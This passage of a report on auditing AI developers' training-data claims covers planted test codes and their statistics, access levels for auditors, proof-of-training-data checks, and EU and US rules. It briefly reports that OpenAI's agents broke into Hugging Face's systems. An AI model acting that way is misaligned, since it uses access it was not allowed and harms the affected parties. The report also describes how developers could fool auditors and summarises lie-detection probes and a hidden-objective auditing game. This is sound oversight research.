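| 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 | The test works, and the result supports the claim |
| 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 | The test has no demonstrated power |

In the first case, six or more correct answers from the opted-out group would occur by chance in about 1 in 1,900 audits. This conclusion doesn't depend on the opted-in group. The result shows that the codes reached the model, but not whether the company deliberately ignored the setting or a faulty data pipeline copied the wrong files.

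In the second case, the auditor needs the opted-in group for comparison. If the company had ignored the setting, the 13 correct answers would have fallen at random between the two groups, and one or none would have landed in the opted-out group in about 1 of every 800 audits. The auditor can therefore reject the idea that the company treated both groups alike.

The auditor can't rule out that the company used some of the opted-out conversations. With 95% confidence for each limit, the true rate of correct answers could be as high as 4.7% in the opted-out group and as low as 7.1% in the opted-in group. Subtracting the 1% due to guessing leaves 3.7% and 6.1%, so the company could have used opted-out conversations at up to 60% of the rate it used opted-in ones. With 1,000 accounts in each group and the same proportions of correct answers, this limit would fall to about 7%.

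The third case may be the most common. A company may train on only a small share of the conversations it is allowed to use. If it selects one in a thousand, 100 opted-in accounts with one conversation each will contribute a tenth of a conversation on average. It may also remove anything that looks like an identifier, or use the conversations only as prompts for reinforcement learning, which never trains the model to write the code. Without the opted-in group, the auditor might have reported the opted-out result as evidence that the company honored the opt-outs.

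To test deletion with the same design, the auditor would add a third group of opted-in accounts and delete their conversations before the company starts training. If codes from the intact accounts are detectable and codes from the deleted ones are not, the result is evidence that the company follows its deletion policy. To test unlearning, she would have to find the codes in one version of the model, request deletion, and look for them again in the next version.

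### When the developer controls what the auditor sees

All of this assumes that the developer doesn't interfere with the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that an auditor with only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's output on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

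Randomly drawn codes can help an auditor detect some filters. If the developer blocks any answer that matches its training data, the model will never pick the real codes it was trained on. With 1,000 planted codes, a model guessing at random should pick about ten correctly, and it would pick none in only about 1 of every 23,000 audits. A complete absence of correct answers would therefore suggest a filter, which must have had access to the codes. A more careful developer could avoid detection by having the model answer such questions at random.

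A developer could also give the auditor a different model from the one it sells. She could check by asking the same questions through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers with those from the audit interface. A clear difference would show that the two systems, or their settings, differ. Matching answers would be reassuring only if the developer couldn't recognise her ordinary accounts and hadn't altered both systems.

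In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated one way a developer could doctor its answers to an auditor. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that each made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. The simulated developer sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flipped but the classifier's confidence stayed about the same. The auditor trained a separate neural network, called a probe, to tell honest responses from substitutes.

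With predictions alone, the probe had an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries the auditor made. On average, adding the logit raised the AUC by 0.08. Adding the classifier's last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Substitution may be easier to detect in a chatbot's paragraph, which contains far more information than a yes or no. But the experiment shows that more queries do not help if the visible output contains no trace of the manipulation.

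### How much further access helps

Goyal and colleagues used two other tasks to test whether more queries or computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access. One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger probe helped much more than access to the classifier's internals. With larger probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

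The remaining task was to decide whether an answer from one of four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, was a lie. With the answer's text alone, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 labelled answers but no hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for an auditor with 100 labelled answers and one hidden layer. With 3,000 labelled answers and one hidden layer, the AUC was 0.98.

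These gains often disappeared when the kind of lie changed. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the type of lie used to train the probe and 0.67 on other types. For one of the new types, access to hidden layers made detection worse. The charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate the performance an auditor with one attempt should expect.

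None of the three tasks concerned training data, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to such data for future work. Their results therefore don't show how many queries an auditor checking an opt-out claim would need to make up for not having logits. The experiments described in earlier sections are more relevant to that question, but their results differ. Having only text barely reduced PETAL's performance on a narrowly fine-tuned medical model, but testing a preference pair without logits would take hundreds of thousands of requests.

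In an earlier experiment, called an auditing game, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model through an API did not. Because the first team had both weights and data, the comparison doesn't show how much each helped, and there were too few teams to estimate how often either kind of access succeeds. Finding an unwanted goal is also a different task from checking whether particular records were in the training data.

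### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need the model's weights (white-box access) and information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, documentation, data and internal test results (outside-the-box access). For auditing alignment data, this information matters more than the weights, because an auditor without it still has to infer which conversations the developer used.

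A general objection to black-box audits is that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the result depends on which ones the auditor tries. This applies strongly to claims that a record was excluded from the data, because a model may reveal the record only after a particular opening that the auditor never tries.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They say that a system's own responses are clearly evidence about that system, while other evidence can be less conclusive. For example, a developer's training code may not be the code that produced the deployed model. Auditors can also apply the same black-box test to different systems and easily repeat it after an update. But Cen and Alur accept that such a test can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and they say that auditors will often need log probabilities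 or other information too. They consider full access to the training process unnecessary in many cases.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor needs the assistant's answers to test how it treats patients, and at some point needs the dataset to test what the developer left out of it. An audit of a data claim benefits from both, because records can be incomplete and only the deployed model's answers show what patients receive.

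Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access to training data and weights. Both are trade secrets, and the data may contain private conversations that users never agreed to share with an auditor. Even access through an API can help a rival copy a model or extract its training data, as Goyal and colleagues note. Audits also cost money and take staff time. In 2021, when the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google told legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

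Developers can reduce some of these risks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues describe letting an auditor run any computation on a model without being able to copy its weights. An auditor could also work in a secure room at the company, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it.

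Recent practice has been more restrictive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only outside investigation was by METR, which evaluates AI systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets.

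### Training records and proofs

An auditor who receives a dataset still has to check that it is the one the developer used. A company could train on conversations from users who had opted out, then remove those conversations from the copy it gives her. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data protocol as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The protocol should nearly always pass an honest developer and fail one that reports a different dataset.

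In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the scheme combines three checks that need less.

The first check is to retrain a few short segments of the training run. The verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, trains on the records the transcript lists next, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. An exact match isn't possible because hardware introduces small random differences.

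The second check uses the fact that a model briefly fits its most recent training records better than other text. For a record $d$ and weights $W$, the verifier computes

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = (\text{average loss on held-out records}) - (\text{loss on } d).$$

This score should jump between the copy saved just before the model trained on $d$ and the one saved just after. The verifier can also use the size of the jumps to estimate how many listed records the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold that 10% of held-out records fall below, and only 1% of the listed records fall below it when the developer has trained on them all. If the developer skipped half, about 5.5% would fall below the threshold. The ratio 5.5/10, or 55%, is an estimated upper limit on the share it skipped. The verifier can use high ratios to choose which segments to retrain.

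The third check makes it hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same weights, as Kong and colleagues did with their forged logs. The developer computes a hash of every record, a short code that changes completely if even one character is altered. The developer then combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the records. If the developer later replaces a record, the seed changes and the listed order no longer fits the saved weights.

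If the verifier examines 1% of the records, the second and third checks add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting the compute for retraining segments. In experiments on GPT-2, the combined checks detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs, transcripts with invented intermediate weights, and large amounts of undeclared data added to one segment.

The protocol has serious limits for alignment data. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and RLVR, because the model writes the training text during training and nobody can fix the data in advance. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use fixed data, so the protocol could in principle apply to them, but the main experiments covered only pretraining. The memorisation signal also weakened towards the end of training as the learning rate fell, which may be a problem for alignment stages that use low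 learning rates throughout.

The protocol also misses small additions to the training data. Choi and colleagues say that it cannot yet detect copyright violations. It would probably also miss a few opted-out conversations among 50,000 preference pairs. A verifier needs the weights, the data, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and must keep everything secret. Choi and colleagues describe their checks as heuristics that new attacks may defeat.

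In principle, a developer could provide a stronger guarantee by publishing a cryptographic proof that a particular training program, run on data with particular hashes, produced the weights. Choi and colleagues rejected this approach in 2023 because it was impractically slow. Hardware attestation is faster. The processor signs a record of the program it ran and the hashes of the files it loaded. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker and also needs a signed record from the servers that run the product, because otherwise the developer could train the model further elsewhere before releasing it.

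Even a perfect proof only connects a model's weights to the files it was trained on. It cannot show that a file described as "opted-in conversations" contains only those. To check this, the auditor would have to compare the file with the company's account records, and she would need some reason to trust those records.

Brundage and colleagues use four levels for how much an audit relies on the company's statements. The first level is the best of current practice, and the second uses more non-public information and relies less on those statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A finding about the health assistant's data should therefore name the version tested,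 since the next version may have been trained on new conversations.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers describe their main data sources, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and text generated by other models. The template covers alignment data as well as pretraining data, but developers don't have to list individual records.

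A patient can't learn from such a summary whether the company used her conversation, but auditors get a public statement they can test. If a developer declares that it used no conversations from its own users, auditors could use planted codes to refute that without opening its files.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the related question of when a model is anonymous, and therefore outside data protection law, in its Opinion 28/2024. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The likelihood of extracting people's data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The board told authorities to consider a developer's documentation and the model's resistance to attacks, including membership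 inference and extraction.

If an auditor can extract a patient's details from text outputs alone, that is therefore strong evidence against a claim of anonymity. A failed attempt only weakly supports the claim, because someone else might reasonably have logits, the weights or a better attack. Regulators are in a better position than most auditors because, as Cen and Alur note, EU data protection law gives them broad authority to test compliance, although they must limit their handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate.

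In the United States, the newest commitments are voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 agreement between President Trump and major AI companies as a continuation of self-regulation, with a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

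None of the announced dates concerns training data. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom a company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists. The auditors under the December commitment are external, and their contracts usually set the scope of their work. What each company agrees to will determine whether its auditors can examine preference data, compare it with opt-out records or plant test conversations.
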